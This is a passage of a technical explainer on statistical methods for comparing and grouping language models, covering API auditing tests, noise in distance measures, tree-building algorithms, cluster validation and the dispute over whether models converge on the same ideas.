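| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The test rejected unaltered copies about 5% of the time and could barely detect 8-bit Gemma. In a harder version that compared characters, raising the average from 10 to 50 samples per passage increased the power to detect 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 0.30 to 0.96.

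In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies offering four Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit reference versions, and eleven did, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was as far from the reference copy (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A tree that included Perplexity's version could therefore have placed it as far from Llama as a model from another company.

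The researchers also used MMD to group 13 models, raising the average number of samples per passage to 100 to reduce error. Models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size, but some generations of GPT were far apart. The researchers suggest this could reflect different training data or procedures.

### What rejecting equality shows

Rejecting equality shows that two configurations give different answers, but their weights may still be the same. When Gao and colleagues compared models at a temperature of 1 with the same models at 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the change 97% to 100% of the time. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference copy's, which a lower temperature could also have caused.

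Chat templates can also make identical weights look different. Gao and colleagues compared the token counts of their prompts with the counts each service reported. The standard Llama 3.1 template includes the current date, but the reported counts matched the older Llama 3 template, so the researchers used that one. By October 2024, Together.ai had switched to the template with the date. Repeating the test with the old template might then have shown a difference even though the weights were the same.

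A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than the reference copy. Fireworks's Llama 3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of HumanEval problems, compared with 67% for the reference copy.

With enough samples, a test of whether two response distributions are the same will reject even when the difference is trivial. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether "RA Fisher" was great and whether "R.A. Fisher" was great. It said yes about 87% of the time to the first question and 95% to the second. With 168,700 samples of each, the p-value was practically zero. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the periods may not explain the whole shift. Either way, few people would want a test to attribute the two sets of answers to different models.

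Failing to reject doesn't show that two models are identical, as the results for Gemma show. With ten samples per passage and a character-level comparison, the test distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only about 75% of the time. When the test can't distinguish the models in a group, the reason may be that it had too few samples.

Testing every pair of models can also produce false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so at the 5% level an analyst should expect nine or ten rejections even if all the models are identical. For building a tree, the estimated distance between each pair and its uncertainty are more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

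### Later tests

Later tests are designed to distinguish harmless changes from important ones. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm compare answers to a new question with answers to several equivalent wordings of an original question. They reject the null hypothesis only if the new frequency is far from all the original frequencies. Adding wordings without adding samples makes the test weaker, because one of the noisy original frequencies is more likely to be close to the new one by chance. The analyst also has to decide which wordings count as equivalent.

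*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service and ranks that reply against many from a local copy of the model. If both use the same model and settings, every rank is equally likely. A company is less likely to notice this test because the prompts can look like ordinary traffic.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a company secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model, while allowing for honest differences in temperature, default system prompts and repetition penalties. It finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole are about as probable as the advertised model's own replies would be, then counts the individual replies that are still extremely improbable. It compares this count with the counts from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model.

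When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Adapted versions of the two older tests, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, never detected the substitution in the main comparison. This is strong evidence that a single reference copy is a poor standard for judging honest services. The result is less informative about trees, where the usual question is whether the whole model is different, which is easier to detect than a 10% mixture.

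When an older Qwen model from one host replaced 10% of a newer model's replies, and users had default settings, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution 69% of the time. It never detected the substitution when the same older model came from its developer's own platform.

Karvonen and colleagues' method needs more cooperation from the service, which must use the same random seed as the tester. More than 98% of tokens should then match exactly. The method can detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though differences between processors made this harder for one Qwen model. Bruckner compares one-word answers from many models instead of using a single reference, so the same data can show which family a model resembles and whether it matches its advertised name.

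### Data kernel perspective space

The *data kernel perspective space* method is the one that Acharyya and colleagues use to map models from their free-form replies. It averages r replies to each of m questions before comparing the n models. Written out in full, their error bound is

**error ≤ 2LωC√Γ × n/√(m·r) + Γ/r.**

Here Γ limits the variance of any model's replies to one question, L limits the size of the averages, ω limits how often extreme averages occur, and C is an unspecified constant. The probability that the bound holds approaches 1 as the number of models grows.

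The second term, Γ/r, is the noise floor. If Γ is 0.2, the floor is 0.2 with one reply per question, 0.02 with ten and 0.005 with forty. The number of questions doesn't change it. The method doesn't subtract the floor, but the analyst can.

The first term shrinks as the number of questions or replies increases, but it grows with the number of models. If the number of questions stays fixed, the proof requires r to grow faster than n², so going from 10 to 20 models takes more than four times as many replies per question, or more than eight times as many requests in total. The proof also assumes that L, which limits the combined size of a model's averages for all questions, does not change with the number of questions. That combined size normally increases as the analyst adds questions. If L grows in proportion to √m, adding questions no longer lowers the bound, although it may still lower the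 actual error.

Another result bounds the error in the models' positions. If no position is off by more than κ, two models that appear more than 2κ apart must really differ. With κ = 0.1, a gap of 0.25 on the map shows that they differ, but a gap of 0.15 doesn't.

κ is hard to calculate in practice because the constants are unknown. Acharyya and colleagues set C to 0.0005 in simulations with 5 to 25 models, and the resulting bound was 2.5 to 7 times the actual average error. They also tested the bound on replies from Gemma 2 2B, using two questions and about 300 replies to each for eight models. The bound held every time, but the models had at most four distinct profiles between them.

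Applied studies often use far fewer replies. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, took one reply per question. In one experiment, they made 550 "models" from Llama 2 7B by giving each a different sentence about R. A. Fisher's work in statistics or his support for eugenics. The map clearly separated the two groups of models. One reply was probably enough because all the models shared the same weights, as in the earlier experiment with ten versions of Llama 3. Models from different companies don't share weights, so one reply per question may not be enough to map them.

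All 550 models in the experiment differed only in their prompts, which also shows that the method maps configurations. The bound allows for sampling noise but not for the choice of wording. It also cannot show whether two models are far apart because their weights differ or because one ran at a higher temperature or with a hidden system prompt.

Averages also hide how much replies vary. A model that is always neutral about Fisher could have the same average as one that alternates between praise and condemnation. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) instead uses a distance that compares the whole distribution of replies, and estimates it without bias from repeated samples. The paper treats distances at temperature 0 as exact, but rounding errors can still change replies at that setting.

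The same paper found that the choice of questions strongly affects the map. The researchers trained 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them on data that included politics. Questions about politics separated the two halves much better than questions on unrelated topics. Even after correcting for noise, the distance between two models may therefore be small only because the questions didn't cover the subjects on which the models differ.

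## Building the tree and checking its clusters

Even with good distances, the grouping depends on the method used to build the tree. Average linkage and neighbour-joining can produce different trees from the same distances when some models' answers vary more than others'.

Suppose models A and B are close relatives, and so are C and D. The true squared distance is 0.04 within each pair and 0.08 between models from different pairs. The analyst takes four samples per item. Two samples from the same model disagree 4% of the time for A and C and 32% of the time for B and D. By the noise-floor formula, A and C each add 0.01 to all their distances, and B and D each add 0.08. The expected measurements are:

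| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.13 | | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 | | 0.13 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.13 | |

Average linkage starts with the smallest distance, so it joins A to C at 0.10. B and D are then each 0.15 from that group and 0.24 from each other, so they join the group one at a time. Neither true pair appears in the tree, and adding more items wouldn't fix this.

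### Why neighbour-joining recovers the pairs

Neighbour-joining gives every pair of models a score and joins the pair with the lowest one. With n models, let d(i,j) be the distance between models i and j, and let R(i) be the sum of model i's distances to all the others. The score is

**Q(i,j) = (n − 2) × d(i,j) − R(i) − R(j).**

In the example, R is 0.40 for A and C and 0.54 for B and D. The score for A and B is 2 × 0.13 − 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.68, and C and D have the same score. The score for A and C is 2 × 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.40 = −0.60, and the three remaining pairs also score −0.60. The program therefore joins one of the true pairs first, and either choice leads to the correct tree.

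This works for any number of models. Let aᵢ be the noise that model i adds to each of its distances, and let T be the sum of aᵢ over all models.

1. The distance d(i,j) rises by aᵢ + aⱼ, so the first term of the score rises by (n − 2)(aᵢ + aⱼ).
2. R(i) contains n − 1 distances. Each includes aᵢ and the other model's noise, so R(i) rises by (n − 1)aᵢ + (T − aᵢ), which equals (n − 2)aᵢ + T.
3. R(j) likewise rises by (n − 2)aⱼ + T. Subtracting both sums from the first term leaves −2T.

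Every pair's score falls by the same amount, so the same pair still has the lowest score. In the example, T is 0.18 and every score is 0.36 lower than it would be without noise.

The program then replaces the joined models i and j with a new point u, whose distance from any other model k is (d(i,k) + d(j,k) − d(i,j))/2. The noise in this distance is (aᵢ + aₖ + aⱼ + aₖ − aᵢ − aⱼ)/2, which simplifies to aₖ. The new point adds no noise and the other models' noise terms stay the same, so the proof also covers every later step.

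The noise lengthens the branches at the tips of the tree. A's branch is 0.03 long instead of 0.02, and B's is 0.10 instead of 0.02. Subtracting each model's noise floor before building the tree corrects these lengths and lets average linkage find the right pairs.

### Where neighbour-joining fails

The proof requires each model to add a fixed amount to all its distances, which is no longer true after taking square roots. Suppose the analyst takes one sample per item instead of four, so the noise rises to 0.04 for A and C and 0.32 for B and D. With four models, neighbour-joining chooses the two pairs whose distances have the smallest total. With squared distances it still chooses the true pairs, which total 0.80, compared with 0.88 for either alternative. After square roots, the true pairs total 0.632 + 0.632 = 1.265, while A–C and B–D total 0.400 + 0.849 = 1.249, so it wrongly joins A to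 C.

Taking square roots shrinks large distances by a greater proportion than small ones, which makes the two noisy models look closer than they should. This affects comparisons of free-form replies, because the usual straight-line distance between averaged embeddings is a square root. The analyst can give the program squared distances instead, or subtract the noise before taking the root.

Converting each squared distance d to −log(1 − d) can cause the opposite mistake, because it stretches large distances. If A–C and B–D were the true pairs, with the same noise from one sample per item, their converted distances would total 1.27, compared with 1.16 for either alternative, so the program would join a stable model to a varied one.

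PhyloLM also uses a logarithm, but this problem doesn't affect its trees. Nei's similarity divides by a separate factor for each model, and sampling noise inflates that factor. The logarithm turns each model's inflation into an amount added to all its distances. At eight samples per context, this amount is about 0.20 for a model with a Σp² of 0.2 and about 0.007 for one with a Σp² of 0.9. With enough contexts, the noise lengthens the tips of the tree without changing its branching.

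Chance error is harder to avoid. In the four-sample example, the distances within the true pairs total 0.26, and those within either alternative pairing total 0.34. The gap of 0.08 is twice the length of the inner branch that separates the two true pairs. More noise makes the measured totals less precise without narrowing this gap, so a wrong pairing can have the lowest total in a short questionnaire. This happens more easily when the inner branch is shorter.

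### Measuring agreement between two groupings

To check a tree, the analyst rebuilds it many times and measures how much the groups change. Cutting a tree into clusters gives a *partition*, in which each model belongs to exactly one cluster. The *Rand index* compares two partitions by measuring the fraction of model pairs that are together in both or apart in both. With many small clusters, the index is high even for unrelated partitions, because most pairs are apart in both.

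The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for chance. Let X be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first partition, Y the number in the second, and J the number in both. If the models were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes, J would average E = X × Y / (total number of pairs). The index is

**(J − E) / ((X + Y)/2 − E).**

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose one tree divides six models into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The first tree puts 6 pairs of models together (X), the second puts 7 together (Y), and 4 pairs are together in both (J). With 15 possible pairs, the number expected in both by chance (E) is 6 × 7/15, or 2.8. The adjusted index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, and the unadjusted one is 0.67, although only one model has moved. A low score in a small study may therefore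 reflect one or two unstable models rather than a complete change in the grouping.

### A procedure for checking clusters

1. Enter each model twice. Collect two replicate sets for every model, with different wordings and on different days, and give them to the program as separate leaves. A model passes if its two leaves join each other before either joins anything else. In the example, with four samples per item in each set, average linkage can fail this test. B's two leaves are 0.16 apart but only 0.15 from the group formed by A's and C's leaves. Neighbour-joining should pass, because the true distance between the leaves is zero. If a model fails, collect more data for it or leave it out and rebuild the tree, since one badly placed model can change where others go.

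2. Add some known near-copies. Yax and colleagues compared Qwen1.5 chat models of several sizes with three compressed versions of each. The 8-bit versions were the most similar to the originals, and compression mattered less as the models grew. If a tree places a large model far from its own 8-bit copy, the measurements are probably at fault.

3. Resample the items, wordings and samples separately. The *bootstrap* draws a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some entries appear twice and others not at all. Rebuild the tree from perhaps 1,000 such sets. A group's *support* is the share of those trees that contain it. Use the same drawn items and wordings for every model, and draw samples separately within each model, item and wording. With only three wordings, one draw in nine repeats a single wording three times, so it is better to leave out each wording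 in turn.

Resampling each model's answers adds a second round of sampling noise, which roughly doubles the model's noise floor. Average linkage will then look less stable than it is unless the analyst subtracts the larger floor. Cross-validated distances require resampling separately within each replicate set, because otherwise the same answer can appear in both sets and their errors will no longer be independent.

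4. Rebuild the tree under each wording and temperature. Cut every tree into the same number of clusters and calculate the adjusted Rand index between conditions. Then calculate it between replicate sets collected under identical conditions. If two wordings score 0.50 and two replicates of one wording score 0.55, noise accounts for most of the disagreement. If the replicates score 0.95, the wording is responsible.

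It also helps to build separate trees for different topics, but a group that appears for only one topic may still be real. With mathematical contexts, Yax and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 were only vaguely similar. With programming contexts, 002 and 003 were extremely close and 001 was further away. They suggest that 002 and 003 came from a model trained on code, which would make the grouping real.

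5. Simulate copies of one model. Use one model's answer frequencies to generate as many artificial models as there are real ones, with the same numbers of items and samples and a realistic amount of wording noise. Run the entire analysis on them. Any clusters must come from noise, since the copies are identical. Repeat this many times, once with a stable model as the source and once with a varied one, and record how well separated the clusters are each time.

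Frequencies from small samples make the simulated noise too low. For example, a model that answered "tea" five times out of five will never answer "coffee" in the simulation. With n samples, the simulated sampling noise averages (n − 1)/n of its proper size, so with five samples it is a fifth too low.

6. Simulate models that differ but don't form groups. Real models do differ, so most real data will look more structured than identical copies. A claim that the models fall into separate groups needs a harder comparison. Draw the artificial models' true profiles from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same spread as the real profiles, then add each real model's noise. Clustering programs will divide this cloud too. The real clusters are convincing only if they are clearly better separated than the simulated ones.

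### High support for a false group

Resampling only the items can give strong support to a group that the prompt format created. Yax and colleagues' data contain such a group. They studied 156 models, 111 with open weights and 45 closed. They could give 125 of them bare text to continue, but could reach the other 31 only through chat services.

When the researchers put all the models in one tree, the chat models shared a single branch. Mistral 7B, when it continued bare text, wasn't close to the same model on Mistral's own chat service. If the service ran the weights it advertised, that split was false. The researchers considered the two kinds of access incomparable and drew a separate tree for each. In those trees, most models grouped with their known families.

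Bare-text and chat models showed low similarity on both the mathematical and the programming contexts, so replacing every item did not remove the problem. Resampling the items would probably not have removed it either, because the chat services added markers to all of them and an item bootstrap detects only errors that differ from item to item.

The four-model example shows how high the support can be. Suppose A and C run with a chat template, B and D run without one, and this difference in format adds 0.10 to the squared distance between a model with a template and one without. Even with no sampling noise, the squared distances are then 0.14 for each true pair, 0.08 for A–C and B–D, and 0.18 for the remaining pairs. Both average linkage and neighbour-joining group the models by format. Neighbour-joining can't cancel the format effect, because the effect depends on which two models are compared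 and isn't a fixed amount for each model.

The false pairs' distances total 0.16 and the true pairs' total 0.28, a gap of 0.12. A longer questionnaire increases the bootstrap support for the false pairs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across items, its standard error with 50 items is 0.071, and the false pairs will have support of around 95%. With 200 items, the standard error falls to 0.035 and the support exceeds 99.9%.

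Running all four models in both formats would expose the problem. The tree would first split the eight leaves by format, putting each model's two leaves in different halves. Within each half, A would pair with B and C with D, so the tree would also recover the true relationships.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Determining the number of clusters is even harder than checking which models belong together. A dispute about metaphors illustrates the problem. It concerns clusters of responses rather than models, so a single cluster can contain replies from every model, and one model's replies can fall into several clusters. But the same counting methods apply to models.

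In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted the responses to embeddings, used *principal component analysis* to find the two directions in which the embeddings varied most, and plotted the responses along those directions. They reported that the responses formed "just two primary clusters", a large one based on "time is a river" and a smaller one based on "time is a weaver". They took this as a sign that different models converge on the same ideas.

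Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics, including time. They also reanalysed 2,150 responses about time from 43 of the original study's models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They counted clusters in three ways:

- A *mixture model* describes the data as a set of overlapping clumps and chooses the number that best balances accuracy against complexity.
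- *HDBSCAN* looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones.
- The *spectral eigengap* method links each response to its nearest neighbours and estimates how many weakly connected parts the network has.

| Method | New responses, range over 12 topics | Original responses, all 43 models | Original responses, 15 models at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
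| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 | — |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral eigengap | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

The number of clusters also depends on each program's settings. HDBSCAN requires the analyst to choose a minimum cluster size. In the new data, a minimum of five responses gave a median of 32.5 clusters per topic, and a minimum of 50 gave a median of four.

The two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variance. Its two directions capture 25% to 41% of the variance in the new responses, depending on the topic and the embedding program, and only 18% to 19% in the original ones. Responses that overlap on the plot may be far apart in the other dimensions, so a two-dimensional map of models should include the percentage of variance it captures.

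### "About" or "involving"

The original paper gave the prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but its data came from "Write a metaphor involving time". Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two wordings on 13 of the 15 models; providers had since withdrawn the other two. HDBSCAN found ten clusters with either wording. The spectral method found 13 with "about" and eight with "involving", though the researchers consider this difference weak evidence because it comes from a single setting.

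The mixture model was unstable with both wordings, "about" and "involving". For "about", it fitted almost equally well with 32, 66 or 67 clusters. The "involving" responses were slightly more diverse when the researchers pooled all the language models, but not clearly so within individual ones. The counting method mattered far more here than the wording.

### What the reanalysis concedes

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some coarse settings produce exactly two clusters in the full set of original responses. When they analysed 15 of the original models at a time, to match the size of their own data, HDBSCAN and the spectral method found one to three clusters. They argue that these methods were merging neighbouring clusters. Only the mixture model still found far more than two, and they note that it can divide high-dimensional data too finely. The counts alone are therefore fairly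 weak evidence against the original description.

The content of the responses is stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each response by what it compared time to. Of the original responses, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Of the new ones, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver, and some used more than one. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. But the 43 models aren't the same set as the 25 in the original plot, so the labels aren't a direct test of the smaller cluster on that plot.

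The labels also support the broader claim that models converge, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the responses are concentrated. Much of the variety in the new data came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% chose a river. An analyst who counted each list as several independent answers could mistake a habit of listing options for a wider range of ideas.

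The two groups also disagree about the right baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold used in the dispute. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded it. Answering the same prompt therefore explains much of the similarity, but some convergence remains. Neither study has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

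Despite the convergence, responses retain some information about which model wrote them. In one of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues found about eight different models, on average, among the 50 most similar responses to a prompt. If each model's responses were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that random mixing would give about 22 models.

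A more cautious version of *Artificial Hivemind* addresses part of the criticism. It describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and says that unrelated prompts aren't a matched baseline. It also admits that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, but still maintains that models converge.

Embeddings also combine what a text means with how it is written. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, report that models share meaning but differ in form, and that embedding similarity hides this difference. Building one tree from content labels and another from style features is therefore useful for free-form replies. A group that appears only in the style tree could reflect shared training text, but it is poor evidence of shared opinions.

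### Diagnosing a suspicious tree

Most suspicious patterns in a tree have more than one plausible cause, and an extra run can often distinguish them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Run that would tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model sits alone on a long branch | Varied answers and too few samples, or a real difference | Take four times as many samples. Sampling noise in the squared distances falls to a quarter, while a real difference remains. |
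| A model's two replicate leaves join different groups | Sampling noise, sensitivity to wording, or a change on the server | Collect two new sets on the same day with the same wordings, then change the wordings and the day separately. |
| Stable models from different families form a tight group | Low noise floors, or answers that really are similar | Subtract each model's noise floor and rebuild the tree with average linkage. |
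| One company's models form their own branch | Shared training, a hidden system prompt, or a fixed temperature | Give other companies' models the suspected prompt, then run open-weight models at the suspected temperature. See whether either change moves them toward the branch. |
| Base and chat models separate | The chat template, or the effects of chat training | Run the chat models with and without their templates. |
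| Many models have almost identical profiles | Real agreement, an order effect, or a wording that pushes every model to the same answer | Reverse the options, then try a wording with a different emphasis. |
| Evasive models group together | Similar opinions, or similar rates of refusal | Rebuild the tree without refusals, after collecting enough usable answers from each model. |
| A group has high item support but disappears under another format | A format artefact, or a real difference that only one format reveals | Run every model in both formats and check whether the leaves group by model or by format. |
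| Groups change when the temperature changes | Different noise floors, or preferences of different strengths | Use token probabilities where available, or repeat the comparison with corrected distances. |
| The number of clusters changes with the method | Gradual differences without clear groups, or small groups inside larger ones | Simulate a single cloud of models, then check which real groups persist across settings and are better separated than the simulated ones. |

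## Groupings that persist, and variability as a trait

Many groupings of language models pass at least some of these checks. PhyloLM recovered the documented branching of five Mistral descendants, and larger studies have found family resemblances across hundreds of models. But these studies tested some sources of noise carefully and did not test others.

### 305 models in one tree

Wu and colleagues gave 305 open-weight models from 153 organisations the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks. Each model answered each prompt once at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then used a random projection to compress the embeddings of each model's 600 replies into 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA. The projection roughly preserves the distances between models.

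In the comparison of chat templates, a classifier using this DNA distinguished documented relatives from random pairs with 92% to 93% accuracy when the templates were used. A similar classifier using PhyloLM's distances scored 74%, and a rule that counted models as related only if the same organisation released them scored 59%.

This is good evidence that one reply per prompt can be enough to tell whether two models are related. Sampling noise adds to the distances between both related and unrelated models, but the difference between the two groups is still large enough to detect. The test is fairly easy, though, because two random models usually come from different families. When the researchers used only models that share Qwen's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), accuracy fell to 83–87%. About two-thirds of those pairs were related, so a classifier that always answered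 "related" would have scored nearly 70%.

Wu and colleagues also examined the classifier's false positives and argue that many of these pairs really are related. Of the 15 examples they list, nine pair one Qwen model with another, such as Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 14B. These matches are reasonable if "related" means made by the same developer, but that is a looser meaning than descent from the same weights. In three other examples, the classifier matched a small Qwen3 derivative with Llama 3 8B and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and matched Falcon 7B with a Qwen coding model. Without other evidence of a link, these three look more like false merges than real relationships.

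The choice of questions mattered only moderately. Distances from two separate sets of 200 prompts correlated at 0.78, and the classifier still identified 95% of pairs correctly with prompts made of 100 random words. But a question that pushes every model to the same answer makes unrelated models look alike, so Wu and colleagues are too optimistic in general when they conclude that a poor set of questions may hide relationships but is unlikely to invent them.

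They didn't report how far apart two runs of the same model would be, which makes one of their experiments hard to interpret. When they trained Llama 3 8B further on mathematics problems, its DNA moved 0.69 after ten problems and 0.80 after 10,000. Ten problems seem very few to cause most of the shift. At a temperature of 0.7, the original model's DNA would also have moved if the model had answered the prompts again. If all of the 0.69 were sampling noise and the noise stayed the same, the real shift after 10,000 problems would be √(0.80² − 0.69²), or about 0.40. A second run of the original model would show how much of the 0.69 is noise.

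The same gap affects the tree, which Wu and colleagues built by neighbour-joining. It groups the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Flan models by family and runs roughly from older models to newer ones, although the program had no release dates. The broad structure is therefore probably real. The researchers also infer from branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama, but that conclusion is weaker because varied answers also lengthen a model's branch. They placed the root at the midpoint of the longest path through the tree, so a few models with very varied answers could also move the root.

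### 32 models and 10,000 prompts

Qiao and colleagues studied fewer models with many more prompts. They collected one response from each of 32 models, in six families, to each of 10,000 prompts from 13 benchmarks. For 21 of the models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family. Given the family sizes, choosing neighbours at random would produce about five such matches. Bruckner found a similar result using one-word answers.

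The family resemblance didn't depend on the embedding program. The researchers repeated the analysis with three other programs, one of them 73 times smaller than the original, and found 19 to 22 same-family neighbours. The new distances correlated with the old ones at 0.92 to 0.93. Comparing the individual tokens in two responses instead gave a correlation of 0.98. Family resemblance was weaker, at 14 of 32 models, when the researchers ignored which response belonged to which prompt and compared only the overall pattern of each model's responses.

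All these analyses used the same 320,000 responses. If the four embedding programs agree, the result doesn't depend on which one is used, but new responses might still give a different result. For example, all four programs found that GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were far from every other model. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and writes very differently from modern chat models. The position of Qwen 2.5 72B is more surprising, and a real difference or a fault at its hosting company could explain it equally well. All four programs would find the same outlier in either case. Running the model again on another host would help to distinguish the two explanations.

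The two studies tested different sources of variation:

| Source of variation | 305-model tree | 32-model map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of questions | Two separate sets, and random words | Not tested |
| Embedding program | Three programs | Four programs |
| Way of calculating distances | PhyloLM as an alternative | Four methods |
| Chat template | With and without | Not tested |
| Repeated sampling | Not tested | Not tested |
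| Question wording | Not tested | Not tested |
| Temperature | Not tested | Not tested |
| Host or numerical precision | Not tested | Not tested |

In the larger study, Wu and colleagues ran models below seven billion parameters at 16-bit precision and compressed larger ones to 8 bits, so some of the distance between small and large models may come from compression.

### Have models converged or become less random?

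Qiao and colleagues found that newer models tended to be closer to other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between a model's release date and its average distance from other families. The correlation stayed between −0.52 and −0.55 with the other embedding programs. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models are becoming more alike, though they don't claim to know the cause.

Two old models may account for much of the trend. GPT-2 is the oldest model and the furthest from the rest, and the other outlier, Qwen 2.5 72B, is one of the eight oldest. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy way to check this.

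The trend could also arise if newer models' responses are less random. With one response per prompt, each model's variance adds to the expected squared distance. Suppose the squared distance between two models' average responses is 0.10. The expected squared distance would be 0.30 for two older models that each have a variance of 0.10, and 0.20 for two newer models that each have a variance of 0.05. That is a fall of a third, although the average responses are as different as before. Qiao and colleagues used unsquared distances, but variability raises those too.

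They do report that several recent reasoning models have less spread-out responses. However, they measured the spread across responses to different prompts, which could shrink because a model writes everything in the same style. This measure doesn't show how much a model's responses to a single prompt vary.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide data that show how large this effect could be. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model, 0.750 between two from different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

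Subtracting the similarities from 1 gives distances of 0.250 between different models and 0.143 between one model and itself. Because the embeddings all have the same length, these distances are proportional to the squared distances between embeddings, so the noise-floor formula applies. Of the 0.250 between different models, 0.143 is variation within models and 0.107 is the difference between their average responses. If an analyst compared these models using one response per prompt, more than half of the average distance would come from randomness within each model.

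Davey and colleagues note that, on all 390 prompts, responses from different models were less similar than repeated responses from one model. The formula shows that the expected difference can never be negative, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. Even so, part of the 0.107 difference may not reflect different ideas, because five Qwen3 models included their reasoning in their responses and the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

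Wording seems to have a smaller effect, but it still matters. Using the same embedding program in a separate test of 42 models, Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases. This drop of 0.040 is a little over a third of the 0.107 drop between models, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

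Davey and colleagues also found that the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its responses in that language tended to be. The result held with three embedding programs and after they removed cases where models often answered in the wrong language. If newer models are more competent, they may also be less random, which would reduce the distances between families. The study didn't compare release dates or include commercial models, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

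Repeated responses from both old and new models would settle the question. An analyst could choose 1,000 of the prompts at random and collect two new responses to each from every model, which would take 64,000 requests. The analyst would subtract the noise floor from each pair's squared distance. If the corrected distances still fell with release date, the models' average responses would have converged. If only the self-distances fell, each model would have become more consistent without becoming more like the others. Both could also fall, which would mean the models had converged and become more consistent. The analyst would also need to know the temperature each model ran at.

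### Identifying a model from its text

Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text provide another kind of evidence. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. On the remaining responses, it distinguished GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

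Length and layout account for only part of the signal. For four open-weight chat models, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary prompts, 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. For the five commercial models, accuracy was still 88.9% after the words in each response were shuffled. Much of the signal is therefore in which words a model uses. Classifiers also worked well on prompts from sources that weren't in their training data.

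Changes in sampling had little effect by comparison. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish responses that one model had produced under different sampling settings, it did only slightly better than chance. Gao and colleagues' test detected changes of temperature almost every time, but it compared large sets of responses. The classifier had to judge each response separately, and a single response contains very little information about the temperature, though it contains a lot about which model wrote it.

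Other studies have found similarly stable signals in much shorter answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) used 40 one-word answers to identify which of 94 models had written them, and was right 92.5% of the time. Its method looks for unusual answers that a model repeats. For example, a model that gives "petrichor" where most give "lavender" tends to give it again. The method still worked when the researchers added a system prompt and when they sampled the models repeatedly over several weeks. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on 14 scales. The best predictor of how a model's ratings would differ from the others' on one scale was how they differed on the other scales.

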